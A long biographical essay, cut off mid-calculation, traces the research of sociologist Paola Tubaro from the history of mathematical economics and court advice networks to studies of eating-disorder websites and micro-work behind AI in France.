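# Paola Tubaro: from economics and network sociology to research on the labor behind AI

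## Training in economics and the move to network sociology, to 2009

Paola Tubaro is an economic sociologist and a research director at the CNRS, the French national research organization. Her rank is comparable to full professor, but focused on research rather than teaching. She is known largely for her studies of data work, many of which she wrote with the sociologist Antonio Casilli. Data work is the human labor of producing, labeling and checking data for artificial intelligence. Her profile, *Paola Tubaro*, also lists digital platforms, inequality and disinformation among her subjects, and network science and computer simulation among her tools.

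CASD, the French center that gives researchers secure access to confidential data, introduces Tubaro as "trained as an economist, then as a sociologist". Neither CASD nor her own profile gives a place or date for her sociology training or names her first degree. The earliest article listed in EconPapers' *Details about Paola Tubaro* is from 2002, two years before her doctorate. It is about Pietro Verri and Paolo Frisi, two Italians who tried to express economics mathematically in 1772.

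### What calculus did to the theory of prices

Tubaro defended her doctoral thesis at the University of Paris X Nanterre on 8 November 2004. She had prepared it jointly at Nanterre, under Carlo Benetti, and at the Goethe University in Frankfurt, under Bertram Schefold. Her summary of the thesis, *Les origines de la mathématisation de l'économie* (Tubaro, 2004), starts from the way economists now explain a price. Each buyer and each seller chooses the best option within reach, which is a problem of maximization under a constraint. The market then has to make all those choices compatible, which is expressed as a system of equations.

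Economics students learn to use calculus, the mathematics of continuous change, and Tubaro wanted to know how it entered the field. It is not an obvious fit, because calculus needs quantities that vary smoothly, while many economic quantities come in discrete units and many economic changes are abrupt. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, rejected calculus for economics in 1944, arguing that economic problems differ in structure from those of physics.

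Tubaro studied authors who used mathematics in economics between 1738 and 1863, before the "marginalist revolution" of the last third of the nineteenth century, when the practice is usually said to have begun. She read a handful of them closely, whereas earlier historians had tried to list them all.

The first chapter is about machinery. David Ricardo added a chapter to the 1821 edition of his *Principles* conceding that new machines could hurt workers. An employer who moves some of his workers from making goods to building a machine may keep his profit but have a smaller fund for wages, so some of them have no job to return to. William Whewell in 1831 and John Tozer in 1838 tried to settle the question mathematically. Tubaro treats their models as early accounts of how a firm chooses its technique of production, and of the "technical unemployment" that may follow. She published a separate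 article on Tozer's model in 2008.

In 1850, the German economist Johann Heinrich von Thünen viewed the profit-seeking producer much more favorably, as the precondition of everybody's welfare. He wrote profit as a function and looked for its maximum. In simplified modern notation, a farm that sells its harvest at price *p* and pays each of its *L* workers a wage *w* makes a profit of *p·f(L) − w·L*, where *f(L)* is the size of the harvest. At the maximum the derivative is zero, which gives *p·f′(L) = w*. The farm hires until the last worker adds just enough to cover one wage. Economists call *f′(L)* the marginal productivity of labor, and Tubaro argues that Thünen derived this concept from the mathematical concept of the partial derivative.

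She makes a similar case for Antoine-Augustin Cournot, whose 1838 book is the subject of the last part of the thesis. If a firm sells a quantity *q* at a market price *p* that depends on the total quantity *Q* from all firms, its best output satisfies *p + q·(dp/dQ) = marginal cost*, because selling more also lowers the price a little. Cournot then supposed that there are so many firms that each *q* is infinitely small and can be neglected. The term *q·(dp/dQ)* then drops out, and price equals marginal cost, which is still the textbook condition for perfect competition. This result depends on a notion of the infinitely small that mathematicians have since abandoned. Tubaro concludes that mathematics helped to produce economic ideas as well as express those that people already had.

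The first mathematical statement of a firm seeking maximum profit dates from 1815, but the first of an individual maximizing satisfaction came in 1854, from Hermann Heinrich Gossen. Daniel Bernoulli had written a formula for utility, the satisfaction a person gets from wealth or goods, as early as 1738, but he remained an isolated case. Jules Dupuit studied utility and demand in the 1840s without deriving market demand from individuals who maximize. Gossen did not think he was describing how people behave. He thought they ought to learn to maximize, and wanted universal schooling centered on mathematics so that they could.

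The main finding of the thesis is that the first mathematical models of markets included individual maximizing firms but no comparable individual consumers. Cournot and Dupuit treated consumers as a mass. The sample is small, and an overlooked predecessor of Gossen would shorten the time between the first maximizing firm and the first maximizing consumer. But the stronger half of the argument doesn't depend on dates. Cournot and Dupuit analyzed markets in ways economists still admire without assuming a utility-maximizing consumer, so that assumption can't have been indispensable.

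Tubaro also disputes the view, which she associates with the historian Philip Mirowski among others, that economists took their mathematics from physics. In the cases she studies, mainly Bernoulli and Gossen, she finds influence in both directions.

### Markets with almost no rationality in them

Five years later she returned to the question of whether the rational individual is dispensable, this time using computer simulations. Her 2009 article in the *Journal of Economic Methodology*, "Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?", drew on a family of simulations with "zero-intelligence" traders.

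The economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder made zero-intelligence traders famous in 1993. They took an auction used in experiments with human subjects and replaced the people with programs that bid at random. In the key version, the programs could not trade at a loss. A buyer who values a unit at 10 bids a random number up to 10, a seller whose unit costs 4 asks for a random number from 4 upward, and they trade when a bid meets an ask. The programs had no memory, learning or strategy. They still captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders did, and prices moved toward the level at which supply equals demand.

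If that holds generally, the rules of the auction produce much of what economists had attributed to the people in it. Researchers dispute how generally it holds. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that the random traders' prices miss the predicted level when the supply and demand curves have other shapes.

Zero-intelligence traders are a very basic example of an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many simple actors follow rules and the researcher observes their joint behavior. Tubaro wrote a general appraisal of such models in economics in the same year, also as a question of method. Her work on these models shifts attention from how a trader thinks to the arrangement in which traders meet. But she had already published with sociologists by 2009, so the dates don't support a simple sequence in which this work led her from economics to sociology.

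### Who asks whom at the Commercial Court of Paris

Emmanuel Lazega, a sociologist at Université Paris Dauphine, and Lise Mounier, of the Centre Maurice Halbwachs in Paris, had been studying the city's Commercial Court since 1999. Tubaro co-wrote articles from the study, published from 2008, with them and Tom Snijders, the statistician who developed its main method. Lazega was later the guarantor, and Snijders a jury member, for *Decoding the platform society* (2019), her habilitation, the French qualification for supervising research.

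Their field was social network analysis, the study of people or organizations through the pattern of ties among them. Lazega, Lemercier and Mounier explain in *A Spinning top model of formal organization and informal behavior* (2006) that the court's judges are unpaid business people, elected for two or four years at a time and limited to fourteen years in total. They handle about 12% of France's commercial litigation. The court has twenty chambers and moves its judges to a new one every year, partly to keep bankers from concentrating in the chambers that deal with bankruptcies. The court suits network analysis well because the judges consult one another a great deal, as the cases are complicated and the law often leaves room for discretion.

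In the autumns of 2000, 2002 and 2005, interviewers gave each judge a list of all the others and asked them to mark those whose advice they had sought on a complex case, outside formal deliberations. The answers form an advice network, a record of who asks whom for advice within an organization.

A hypothetical court of five judges shows what researchers can measure with such a record. At the first survey, Aubry and Colin sit in the same chamber. By the second, the court has rotated all five judges, and Aubry now sits with Blanc and Colin with Duval.

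| Judge | Asks, first survey | Number who ask this judge | Asks, second survey | Number who ask this judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aubry | Colin, Engel | 1 | Blanc, Engel | 1 |
| Blanc | Engel | 0 | Aubry, Engel | 1 |
| Colin | Aubry, Engel | 2 | Duval, Engel | 1 |
| Duval | Colin, Engel | 0 | Colin, Engel | 1 |
| Engel | nobody | 4 | nobody | 4 |

A judge's "indegree" is the number of colleagues who ask that judge for advice, and it is the simplest measure of how central someone is. Engel has an indegree of 4 both times, though no rule of the court makes Engel an adviser. Aubry and Colin ask each other at first, which is a reciprocated tie, and stop when they no longer share a chamber. Duval asks Colin, Colin asks Engel, and Duval also asks Engel; network researchers call this pattern transitive. A researcher can see all of this only by combining the five judges' answers.

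The real court looked much like this on a larger scale. Lazega and colleagues estimated in 2006 that sharing a chamber multiplied the odds of an advice tie by about six (a coefficient of 1.79 on a logarithmic scale), other things equal. Because chambers changed every year, many of these ties did not last. But everybody consulted a small group of mostly senior judges, which remained stable despite the turnover. Among judges who answered both the 2000 and 2002 surveys, the correlation between their indegrees in the two years was 0.9. In the "spinning top" of the title, the rotating chambers are the body and the stable elite is the axis.

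Between 2002 and 2005 the correlation fell to 0.7. To find out what had changed, the researchers used Siena, Snijders's program for analyzing networks over time. Siena models the change between surveys as a long series of small steps. At each step one judge may add or drop one adviser, and the probability of each option is proportional to *exp(β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + …)*. Each *s* measures a feature of the network that would result, such as the number of reciprocated ties or the popularity of the judge's advisers, and each *β* is the weight of that feature. The program adjusts the weights until the simulated networks resemble the observed ones.

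In both periods, judges preferred advisers who were already popular. In the first, they also avoided colleagues who themselves asked for a lot of advice, and the network became more centralized. In the second, that avoidance was no longer statistically significant, and some of the central judges lost ground to newcomers. Lazega and his co-authors suspect that overloaded advisers send some requests elsewhere. They expect the cycle to repeat, although three surveys can show only one rise and one fall.

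### Norms against status

Tubaro was not an author of the 2006 article or the research report that followed it. Her work on the study concerns what the judges believed. For the 2005 survey, reported in *Partage des compétences et des usages du monde des affaires* (2007), Lazega and Mounier interviewed 151 of the court's 164 judges and had them comment on three recent judgments from other courts, all in areas where the law gives no immediate answer. One was an unfair competition case, which raised the questions of how much the loser should pay and whether a company should receive "moral" damages, for harm that is not material.

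Judges who were both lawyers and bankers were less punitive here than their colleagues, and judges from the construction industry were more punitive. Other judges consulted the banker-lawyers and the longest-serving judges most. Lazega and Mounier offer a fairly innocent explanation for the banker-lawyers' role. Only half of the judges had a law degree, so the rest needed legal advice, and a colleague who could give it had quite likely worked in a bank. They still worried that the court might come to favor an industry if judges from that industry did much of the advising.

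In *Réseaux et controverses* (2008), Lazega and Mounier then worked with Tubaro and Snijders to analyze the judges' opinions together with their advice network. They report that most judges said they were punitive, yet aligned themselves with the banker-lawyers, who tended not to be. The banker-lawyers also became more central over time, because popular advisers attract more requests. The four researchers conclude that this gave the banker-lawyers a strong influence on the court's decisions.

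In *Norms, status and the dynamics of advice networks*, Lazega, Mounier and colleagues (2012) used the same case to test whether people take advice from those who share their values, as a sociologist might expect. They measured how close any two judges were in punitiveness and did not find that closeness made an advice tie more likely once they allowed for status. This fits an older theory of the sociologist Peter Blau, in which people who ask for advice recognize the adviser's standing in return. It also explains how a minority view could be influential in the court, since judges did not pick their advisers for agreeing with them.

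The claim about actual decisions seems to me the least secure, because the evidence consists of comments on test cases and reports of who consulted whom. Lazega and Mounier had themselves called the differences between industries hypotheses to be checked against the court's real judgments. They also described the banker-lawyers' dominance as fragile. Tubaro, Lazega and Mounier wrote about another of the test cases, a conflict among shareholders, in a 2011 chapter.

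### A simulated court

Siena estimates which tendencies fit the surveys. Tubaro and Juliette Rouchier instead wrote down rules that the court's judges might be following and simulated judges who followed them. Rouchier and others had built a first model in 2007 to see how different assumptions about the judges' rationality would change the shape of the advice network, a question close to the one Tubaro was asking about traders.

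Rouchier and Tubaro (2009), in *Can opinion be stable in an open network with hierarchy?*, added opinions to it. Their simulated judges look for advisers who are senior, have a high reputation or resemble them, and the advice they receive can change their views. The network is "open" because real judges leave after at most fourteen years and new ones arrive. Rouchier and Tubaro asked whether a court can keep something like a culture of its own when its members keep changing. They ran the criteria singly and in combination, compared each resulting network and the movement of opinion within it with known facts about the court, and selected the most credible combination. A good match shows that a rule is sufficient to produce the pattern, but another rule might produce it too.

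### Access to official data

By the end of 2008, Tubaro had a third line of work, with Roxane Silberman, on researchers' limited access to microdata, the detailed records on individual people and firms that national statistical offices hold. Confidentiality rules restrict who may use these records. The University of Greenwich's *Items where Greenwich Author is "Tubaro, Paola"* includes a talk that the two gave in Luxembourg in December 2008, at a meeting of European data archives and statistical offices, and another in Tampere, Finland, in May 2009. The European Union funded the work under its Seventh Framework Programme. In 2010 it led to an audit of researchers' access to official statistics across Europe, which Tubaro and Silberman wrote with five other authors for the Council of European Social Science Data Archives.

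It is unclear who employed Tubaro during these years. The earliest post her profile lists is at the University of Greenwich in London, which she held until December 2015. Her 2009 appraisal of agent-based economics appeared in the working papers of EconomiX, a research center at Nanterre. This suggests she kept a link with the university where she took her doctorate, but it doesn't establish that she had a job there.

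## The Greenwich years: online communities, privacy and network methods, 2009 to 2015

Tubaro worked at the University of Greenwich, in London, from 1 December 2009 to 31 December 2015. The dates come from *Awareness raising of the benefits of online social networks*, which the university submitted to Britain's 2021 national assessment of research. By 2014 she was a Reader, a British rank just below full professor. She directed the business faculty's doctoral program and coordinated research in its department of international business and economics.

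She worked on several subjects at once. She and Ana Marr studied microfinance in India, Peru and Tanzania, including lending partnerships between organizations. She wrote with Alessandro Lomi and Francesca Pallotti, a network researcher who joined Greenwich in 2013, about how far the effects of ties between organizations spread. She continued her work with Silberman on access to official data, and in 2014 she published an article on how the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen read Gossen, one of the main figures of her thesis.

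Tubaro's most important collaborator for her later career was Antonio Casilli, a sociologist then based at the engineering school Télécom ParisTech and the Centre Edgar Morin in Paris. They began working together before she moved to London. The earliest joint work in the University of Greenwich's list of her publications is "The anorexic decision", a paper on anorexia and personal networks that they presented with Michael Dandrieux in Amsterdam in December 2008. Much of Tubaro and Casilli's early work together was about eating disorders. They later founded DiPLab, a research program on platform labor.

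### A survey of people who use eating-disorder websites

Since the late 1990s, people with eating disorders have run websites, blogs and forums where they call anorexia "ana" and bulimia "mia". Journalists and politicians called these sites "pro-ana" because some of their writers seemed to praise thinness. France had about 600 of them in 2010.

In *Ten years of Ana*, Casilli, Tubaro and Araya reviewed 57 publications about such sites, published from 2000 to August 2010. Most of the empirical studies analyzed what people had written online. Very few researchers had collected their own data through questionnaires, interviews or experiments, and those who had typically used small samples. Researchers therefore knew much more about the sites' content than about the users' health or friendships.

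ANAMIA, which started in January 2010 with funding from the French national research agency, was meant to fill that gap. Casilli coordinated it and Tubaro was one of the principal investigators. Its web survey ran in 2011 and 2012, in French and English, and 284 people completed it. The researchers interviewed 37 of them for 50 to 90 minutes each. *You see yourself like in a mirror* (Pallotti, Tubaro and colleagues, 2016) reports that respondents were 22 years old on average and that about 95% were women. France and Britain were useful to compare because they are similar in many respects, but French women had the lowest average body-mass index (weight relative to height) in Europe and British women the highest.

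Nobody has a list of the people who use eating-disorder websites, so ANAMIA could not map a whole network the way the Commercial Court study had. Instead, it studied personal networks, which consist of the ties one respondent reports and the ties among the people named. Respondents drew these networks on their own screens, using a tool built into the questionnaire. They also said how close they were to each person and whether they were in touch online, face to face or both.

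The average network had 15 people, or 10 without online-only contacts. Pallotti and her co-authors suggest that the illness shrinks people's networks and that they use the internet to rebuild them. That is plausible, though a single survey can't show that a network has shrunk.

The users differed somewhat from what the press had imagined. In *Eating disorders*, a summary published by IMT, the group of engineering schools that includes Télécom ParisTech, Casilli reported that fewer than 20% had anorexia alone. About half had a body-mass index in the normal range, which made it harder for them to get treatment. They did not generally refuse medical care. More than half of those with a disorder were in treatment, usually with several professionals and for three or four years, but they often found it insufficient.

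### Support, and its price

In *"Pro" ana?*, Tubaro draws on a typology of four kinds of support to describe what respondents got from the websites: information, emotional support, practical help and companionship. For a minor problem such as hair loss, respondents mostly wanted information, and acquaintances on a forum were often enough. A serious problem such as a hospital stay also called for empathy and sometimes material help.

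A group in which everybody knows everybody usually offers a lot of solidarity, but its members also watch and judge one another. This is a problem for someone who wants help with an eating disorder but doesn't want the whole school to know. Tubaro and Lise Mounier found that respondents dealt with it by splitting their networks and talking about the disorder on a forum or blog whose members had almost no links to their family, classmates or Facebook contacts. One respondent explained, "On my blog, I am the one that nobody suspects."

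Pallotti and her colleagues tested a related idea statistically. They showed respondents nine drawn silhouettes, from very thin to very large, and asked which one they looked like, which they would like to look like and which other people said they looked like. The distance between the first two answers measures dissatisfaction, and the distance between the first and third measures the difference between how respondents see their own bodies and how they think others see them.

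To measure how tightly knit a network was, the researchers started from density, the share of possible ties among a respondent's contacts that actually exist. They then counted a shared setting, such as a school class, as half a tie:

*adjusted density = (L + 0.5·S) / (0.5·n·(n − 1))*

Here *n* is the number of contacts, *L* the number of ties among them and *S* the number of affiliations they share. Five contacts make ten possible pairs. If three pairs know each other and two more pairs only attend the same class, the adjusted density is (3 + 1)/10, or 0.4.

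Respondents with larger networks had smaller gaps between silhouettes, and the effect was strongest among the underweight. Dissatisfaction was greater among respondents with tightly knit networks, except those who were underweight. The proposed explanation is that many contacts who don't know each other give varied feedback, so extreme opinions offset one another, while those who do tend to repeat the same view.

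Pallotti and her co-authors acknowledge that they had no random sample or comparison group, and that a one-time survey cannot establish causation. People who are less ill may find it easier to keep friends. The survey could also easily miss anyone who had been harmed by a site and left it. The dissatisfaction measure is awkward for this population, because an underweight person who wants to stay underweight would register no dissatisfaction. The data therefore do not support their statement that public policy should encourage online socializing. Whether contacts were online or face to face made no statistically significant difference, which is only weak evidence that online contact is harmless.

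The researchers also opposed censorship. Casilli, Tubaro and Fred Pailler argued in 2013 that it doesn't work, since the number of sites had stayed about the same despite repeated threats, and that it does harm by driving communities into hiding, where health professionals can't reach them. The second argument seems better, because a stable number of sites under threat of a ban is weak evidence of what people would do under an actual one. France had threatened the sites' authors but had not made their activity a crime. A bill by the deputy Valérie Boyer passed the lower house of parliament in 2008 but never became law.

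Tubaro proposed instead that health professionals join online groups alongside the users. She wanted these groups to allow pseudonyms and not require a Facebook or Google account, so that people could still keep their participation separate from the rest of their lives.

### The French health bill of 2015

ANAMIA presented its first results in Paris on 14 December 2012, and four members of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, soon cited them in written questions to the government. One of them, Sandrine Doucet, pointed out in *Question écrite n° 15670* that the blogs could carry messages of solidarity and link patients with doctors. The health ministry replied seven months later by listing its existing measures and did not mention the study.

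In March 2015 a large group of deputies proposed adding a new criminal offense to the government's health bill. *Amendement no 1052* (Olivier, Coutelle and colleagues, 2015) set a penalty of a year in prison and a €10,000 fine for inciting someone to seek excessive thinness through prolonged dieting that endangers their health or life. It named "pro-ana" sites as a target and cited a 2006 Stanford study in which 96% of the girls who had visited such sites had learned new ways there to lose weight and hide it. This serious evidence is compatible with ANAMIA's findings, because a website can offer its users both company and dangerous advice.

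The Assemblée nationale adopted the clause at first reading. The ANAMIA researchers then published an opinion piece in the newspaper *Libération*, gave more than 20 interviews and issued a joint appeal with FNA-TCA, a federation of 25 eating-disorder charities. In May and June they met Senator Patricia Schillinger and the Senate's social affairs committee.

Senators removed the clause, and on 15 September they refused to put it back. The Sénat's minutes for that day show that they relied on psychiatrists and on a report by Schillinger that the committee had approved unanimously in 2012. Nobody mentioned ANAMIA in that exchange. The health minister, Marisol Touraine, still supported the clause.

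In November the bill returned to the Assemblée nationale, where the social affairs committee restored the offense. Gérard Sebaoun, who presented this part of the bill for the committee, supported restoring it out of respect for the first vote, but told his colleagues about the risks the ANAMIA researchers had described in *Libération*. The committee's chair, Catherine Lemorton, voted against. She had signed the original proposal in March but said she had changed her mind after listening to professionals.

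Lemorton then proposed deleting the clause. Her written justification in *Amendement no 714* (Lemorton, Laclais and colleagues, 2015) is the best evidence of ANAMIA's influence. It cites the project's 2013 report for the argument that a ban drives people underground, and mentions the joint appeal with the charities. The deputies adopted the amendment on 24 November.

The debate that evening, printed in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (2015), was less about ANAMIA. Only Sebaoun named the study, using it to argue that closing these spaces would make it harder to hear the young women who used them, although he formally gave the committee's opinion against deletion. Lemorton cited what professionals had told her. Touraine, who now supported deletion, credited specialists and members of the committee, and said that patients must not lose contact with the people who could treat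 them. Another deputy, Michèle Delaunay, had looked at the sites herself and feared that they enclosed their users almost like a sect. Boyer regretted the vote and compared the offense to incitement to suicide.

The University of Greenwich's much simpler account states that ANAMIA "prevented the introduction of harmful legislation in France", lists five reasons for the deletion and says that the minutes acknowledge the project as their source. The minutes don't support that last claim. Others were making the same case. AFDAS-TCA, the French association of eating-disorder professionals, had asked for screening and prevention that went beyond criminal penalties in its *Communiqué Officiel* (2015), dated 20 April. ANAMIA clearly gave useful arguments to the people who removed the clause, but it is impossible to know whether they would have removed it anyway. The university also had a reason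 to present its role favourably, since the national assessment rewards research for its effects outside academia.

The university has less evidence for its claim about Italy. In June 2014 a group of Italian deputies led by Michela Marzano proposed fines and prison terms for users of "pro-ana" sites. La Fenice, an Italian charity, cited ANAMIA in its petition against the bill. Tubaro and her colleagues warned against the bill online, and Italian charities invited them to speak. Marzano withdrew the bill on 17 September 2015. The university again says that ANAMIA "prevented" the legislation, but offers no statement from Marzano or anyone else about why she withdrew it. The evidence supports only the more limited claim in a shorter University of Greenwich summary, *The benefits of online social networks for eating disorder sufferers*, that the petitioners cited the research and the bill was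 later withdrawn.

### Simulating forums, riots and privacy

Greenwich lists among ANAMIA's findings that eating-disorder communities tend toward moderate views. This finding comes from a 2014 article in which Casilli, Tubaro and Juliette Rouchier, with whom Tubaro had built the simulated court, presented an agent-based model of a "pro-ana" forum. In the model, radical members, whether they favored the disorder or recovery from it, could split the community into opposing groups but were unlikely to win over everyone. The model alone can't establish that real forums behave this way, though they may well do so.

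Casilli and Tubaro had already used a simulation to intervene in a political debate. During the riots in England in August 2011, Prime Minister David Cameron said the government was considering whether to stop people from using social media to plot violence. Casilli and Tubaro responded with *Social media censorship in times of political unrest* (2012), which adapted a 2002 model of rebellion by the American researcher Joshua Epstein.

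Epstein's simulated citizens move around a grid together with police officers. A citizen rebels if their grievance exceeds the perceived risk of arrest by a certain margin. To estimate the chance of arrest, they look at the number of police officers *C* and of active rebels *A* within sight:

*P = 1 − exp(−k·C/A)*

where *k* is a constant. More police in view make rebellion look riskier, and more rebels make it look safer. Casilli and Tubaro treated social media as something that lets people see farther, and censorship as something that shortens their view. The more censorship they imposed, the more violence the simulation produced over time. Without any, there were still outbursts, but long periods of calm followed them.

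The formula may partly explain this, because a citizen who sees no police estimates the chance of arrest as zero, and people who can't see far will often see none. The result is the opposite of what Cameron expected, but social media do more than let people see farther. Cameron was worried about messages that tell people where to gather, and a longer line of sight represents those poorly.

The third simulation dealt with privacy. In January 2010, Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, said that people had become comfortable sharing more information and that the social norm had changed. Tubaro, Casilli and Yasaman Sarabi challenged the broader idea that privacy is ending in *Against the hypothesis of the end of privacy* (2014). They modeled how an online social network forms when users' ties and privacy strategies influence each other. They concluded that social media do not necessarily end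 privacy, because users' connected decisions can sustain it.

An example much simpler than the book's model shows how that can happen. Suppose users open their profiles to gain contacts and close them again when someone unwelcome, such as an employer, joins the audience. The more contacts they gain, the more likely an unwelcome reader becomes. These users may never settle on complete openness, although they all like to share. In an article the same year, Tubaro also described online privacy as a matter of "negotiation and conflict", and the ANAMIA respondents who kept their blogs separate from Facebook were doing something similar.

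A single believable set of rules under which privacy survives is a good objection to the claim that the end of privacy is inevitable. It doesn't show how many real users protect their information, or how well they succeed. Some people never look at their settings, and a company can collect data that its users have hidden from one another. Answering those questions requires observing real users and platforms.

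### Network drawings and the people in them

A sociogram is a drawing of a network, like those in the ANAMIA survey. Tubaro, Casilli and Mounier had described the on-screen version in the journal *Field Methods*. In 2016, just after leaving Greenwich, Tubaro published an article on using sociograms in qualitative and mixed-methods research with Louise Ryan and Alessio D'Angelo, who were both at Middlesex University in London. Ryan studied migrants' networks, and D'Angelo ran the British Sociological Association's group on social network analysis with Tubaro.

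Sociograms suit this kind of research because a statistician can count the ties in a drawing and calculate its density, and an interviewer can use the same drawing to ask the person who made it why two groups of friends never meet.

Drawing a personal network also raises an ethical problem, because the participant provides information about friends, relatives and perhaps doctors who never agreed to take part in the study. Removing the names may not be enough, since an insider can sometimes recognize a person from their position in the diagram. ANAMIA excluded anyone under 16 and destroyed its participants' contact information. This protected the participants, but it also meant that the researchers could not later ask them whether the removal of the French clause had made any difference to their lives.

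Tubaro, Ryan, Casilli and D'Angelo returned to these questions in 2021, when they introduced a special issue of *Social Networks* on ethics. They called for "collective reflexivity", in which researchers work through ethical problems together. Tubaro's article in the issue, "Whose results are these anyway?", is about what researchers owe participants once a study is over. One option is to give them the results, but in a workplace, managers might also see the network diagram and could use it against the employees who supplied the data.

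## The return to France and the turn to platform labor, 2016 to 2020

In January 2016 Tubaro moved to CNRS and joined the Laboratoire de Recherche en Informatique (LRI), a computer science laboratory in Orsay, south of Paris. She stayed until August 2022, by which time the laboratory had become LISN. Her work moved from a network study of a festival to research on digital platforms and the people who work through them, though her profile gives no reason for the change.

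LRI was an unusual place for a sociologist. Her colleagues there worked on machine learning, and she would soon study the hidden labor behind it. Inria, the national computer science institute, helped fund that research. LRI listed her habilitation under its "Learning and Optimization" group, next to dissertations on causal learning and very small data visualizations, but she defended it at Sciences Po, before a jury from sociology, management and network research.

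### Who listens to whom at a festival about sharing

OuiShare Fest, held in Paris every year from 2013 to 2017, was for people in the "sharing economy", a loose term that covered technology start-ups, charities and public agencies. The May 2016 festival had 1,505 participants, 258 of them speakers, and up to seven sessions at a time. Tubaro (2018), in *Emergent relational structures at a "sharing economy" festival*, used their choices of session to look for a hierarchy among the speakers, since going to hear someone is a small act of deference.

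Her data came from the festival's scheduling app, where participants built a personal program that everybody else could see. She used an exponential random graph model, which tests whether a pattern of ties is more common than expected by chance, after accounting for other patterns. This model resembles the Siena models of the Commercial Court but explains a single network rather than the changes between surveys.

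Speakers tended to go to hear others who worked on the same themes. They also preferred speakers with larger audiences, but founders of organizations had no significant advantage, and veterans of earlier festivals were slightly less popular than newcomers. Speakers did not generally go to hear those who had come to hear them. About 7% of the ties were reciprocated, hardly more than the 6% of all possible ties that existed. Reciprocity was particularly unlikely between speakers who drew the same audience and so competed for it. Tubaro noted that this was ironic at a festival about sharing.

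The hierarchy was mild, however, and only 88 of the speakers had used the app to choose other people's sessions. The app recorded which sessions people planned to attend, so nobody knows who turned up. Tubaro had also collected questionnaire responses, as she explained in *Social Networks*, an article for the organizers. In *Ouishare Fest impact*, Vuaroqueaux (2018) reported that most respondents in a second round in 2017 were already connected, directly or through others, before the event.

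### Platforms as organizations

Tubaro defended her habilitation, *Decoding the platform society*, on 11 December 2019. It is about digital platforms, which are online services that use data to match and coordinate users, workers or firms. Social scientists usually distinguish between firms, which coordinate work by giving employees instructions, and markets, where independent parties agree on a price. Tubaro asked where platforms belong between the two.

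In online platform work, the client and the worker formally count as independent businesses making a one-off deal, as in a market. But the platform may decide who can register, which tasks each worker sees and how the money is paid, which looks more like management. Tubaro argued that platforms are organized structures that distribute resources and create inequalities of wealth and power. She therefore saw them as a continuation of the older "organizational society", in which large organizations shape much of economic life. She also concluded that platforms marginalized the social innovation they had promised.

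This usefully corrects the idea that a platform merely introduces people to each other. It also gives policymakers something to regulate, since somebody wrote the rules that produce the inequalities. The festival study supports it only indirectly, because status among speakers differs from a company's power over workers. Her research on micro-work, well under way by the time of the defense, offers better evidence.

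### DiPLab and its French survey

Micro-work consists of short, standardized online tasks, usually paid by the piece at rates that can be as low as a few cents. Typical tasks are labeling an image, transcribing an invoice or recording a sentence. The best-known platform is Amazon Mechanical Turk, but it had few workers in France. The main French platform was Foule Factory ("crowd factory"), founded in 2014, which accepted only residents of France. It later split into two brands, Yappers and Wirk.

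Micro-work and data work only partly overlap. Someone who answers a paid marketing survey is doing micro-work that may have nothing to do with AI, and an employee who labels images all day in an outsourcing firm is doing data work without a platform. Tubaro and her colleagues mostly wrote about "micro-work" in this period and used "data work" more often later.

She and Casilli founded DiPLab (Digital Platform Labor) to study this work. Funding came from the Maison des Sciences de l'Homme Paris-Saclay, a social science institute; Force Ouvrière, a trade union; France Stratégie, a service of the prime minister's office; and Inria. Foule Factory also supported the project. The first DiPLab paper acknowledges its "logistical and financial support", while a 2020 article mentions only logistical support.

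The publications don't detail exactly who did what. Casilli brought a theory of "digital labor" that treats micro-work as one form of a wider phenomenon, which he set out in his 2019 book *En attendant les robots* ("Waiting for the Robots"). In WageIndicator's *The myth of automation*, he describes the program's central question as who works behind the scenes to make AI possible. Tubaro had long experience of surveys and of measuring groups that official statistics miss, including through the ANAMIA survey with Casilli. Network analysis, her specialty, is nearly absent from the main French publications, although the questionnaire included questions about social capital, the resources people can obtain through their contacts.

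In 2018 the team posted that questionnaire on Foule Factory as a paid task of about 25 minutes and obtained 908 usable responses. They also interviewed 92 people: 72 of the respondents, 14 French workers from international platforms, three African workers who did tasks for French clients, and three clients and platform owners.

The full results appeared in May 2019, in Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues' *Micro-work in France. Behind Automation, New Forms of Precarious Labour?* The co-authors included Clément Le Ludec, then at the Maison des Sciences de l'Homme, and Marion Coville of the University of Nantes. Casilli summarized the report in an announcement, *Yes but who are the persons who micro-work to make France's AI possible?* (Casilli, 2019). The team found 23 platforms accessible from France. Of the respondents, 56% were women, 63% were aged 25 to 44 and 43.5% had at least a bachelor's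 degree. Their earnings from micro-work averaged €21 a month but were very unevenly distributed, and more than 22% of respondents lived below the poverty line.

€21 is not much even as a supplement, but Casilli stressed that some people needed it. The percentages describe people active enough on one platform to find and complete a long questionnaire, so they may not hold for micro-workers in general.

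Also in 2019, Tubaro co-founded the International Network on Digital Labor, which brings together researchers from different disciplines and countries. The Independent Social Research Foundation's page *Professor Paola Tubaro* lists a 2020–21 grant to her and Casilli to consolidate the network, which had been informal.

### How many people do micro-work in France?

Labor force surveys mostly ask about people's main job, so they miss someone who labels photographs in the evening. Platforms publish the number of accounts, which overstates how many people work on them because many sign up and never return. To get a better count, Le Ludec, Tubaro and Casilli estimated in *How many people microwork in France?* (January 2019) that the country had about 15,000 "very active" micro-workers, 50,000 "routine" ones and 250,000 "casual" ones.

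The highest figure starts from the 11 million accounts that seven platforms claimed worldwide. The researchers used SimilarWeb's estimates of web traffic to find the French share. Ferpection, for example, had 50,000 accounts, and 28.9% of its monthly visitors (8,116 of 28,064) came from France, which gives about 14,460 French accounts. They used other evidence for Mechanical Turk and for Foule Factory, whose accounts they counted as entirely French. The total was 319,096, but it depends heavily on ClixSense, a gateway to other platforms, which claimed seven million users and accounted for 130,900 of the French accounts.

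For the middle figure, they added up the monthly French visitors to the pages where people do the tasks, again with a separate estimate for Mechanical Turk. Visits were fairly long, so they assumed nearly all visitors were workers.

The lowest figure comes from "capture-recapture", a method that ecologists use to count animals. Foule Factory's workers had received the questionnaire in two rounds, 23 days apart. There were *n₁* = 505 responses in the first round and *n₂* = 492 in the second, and *m* = 89 people answered both times. If everyone is equally likely to respond, the share of repeat respondents in the second round should equal the share of the whole population that responded in the first. The population is then

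*N = n₁·n₂ / m = 505 × 492 / 89 ≈ 2,792*

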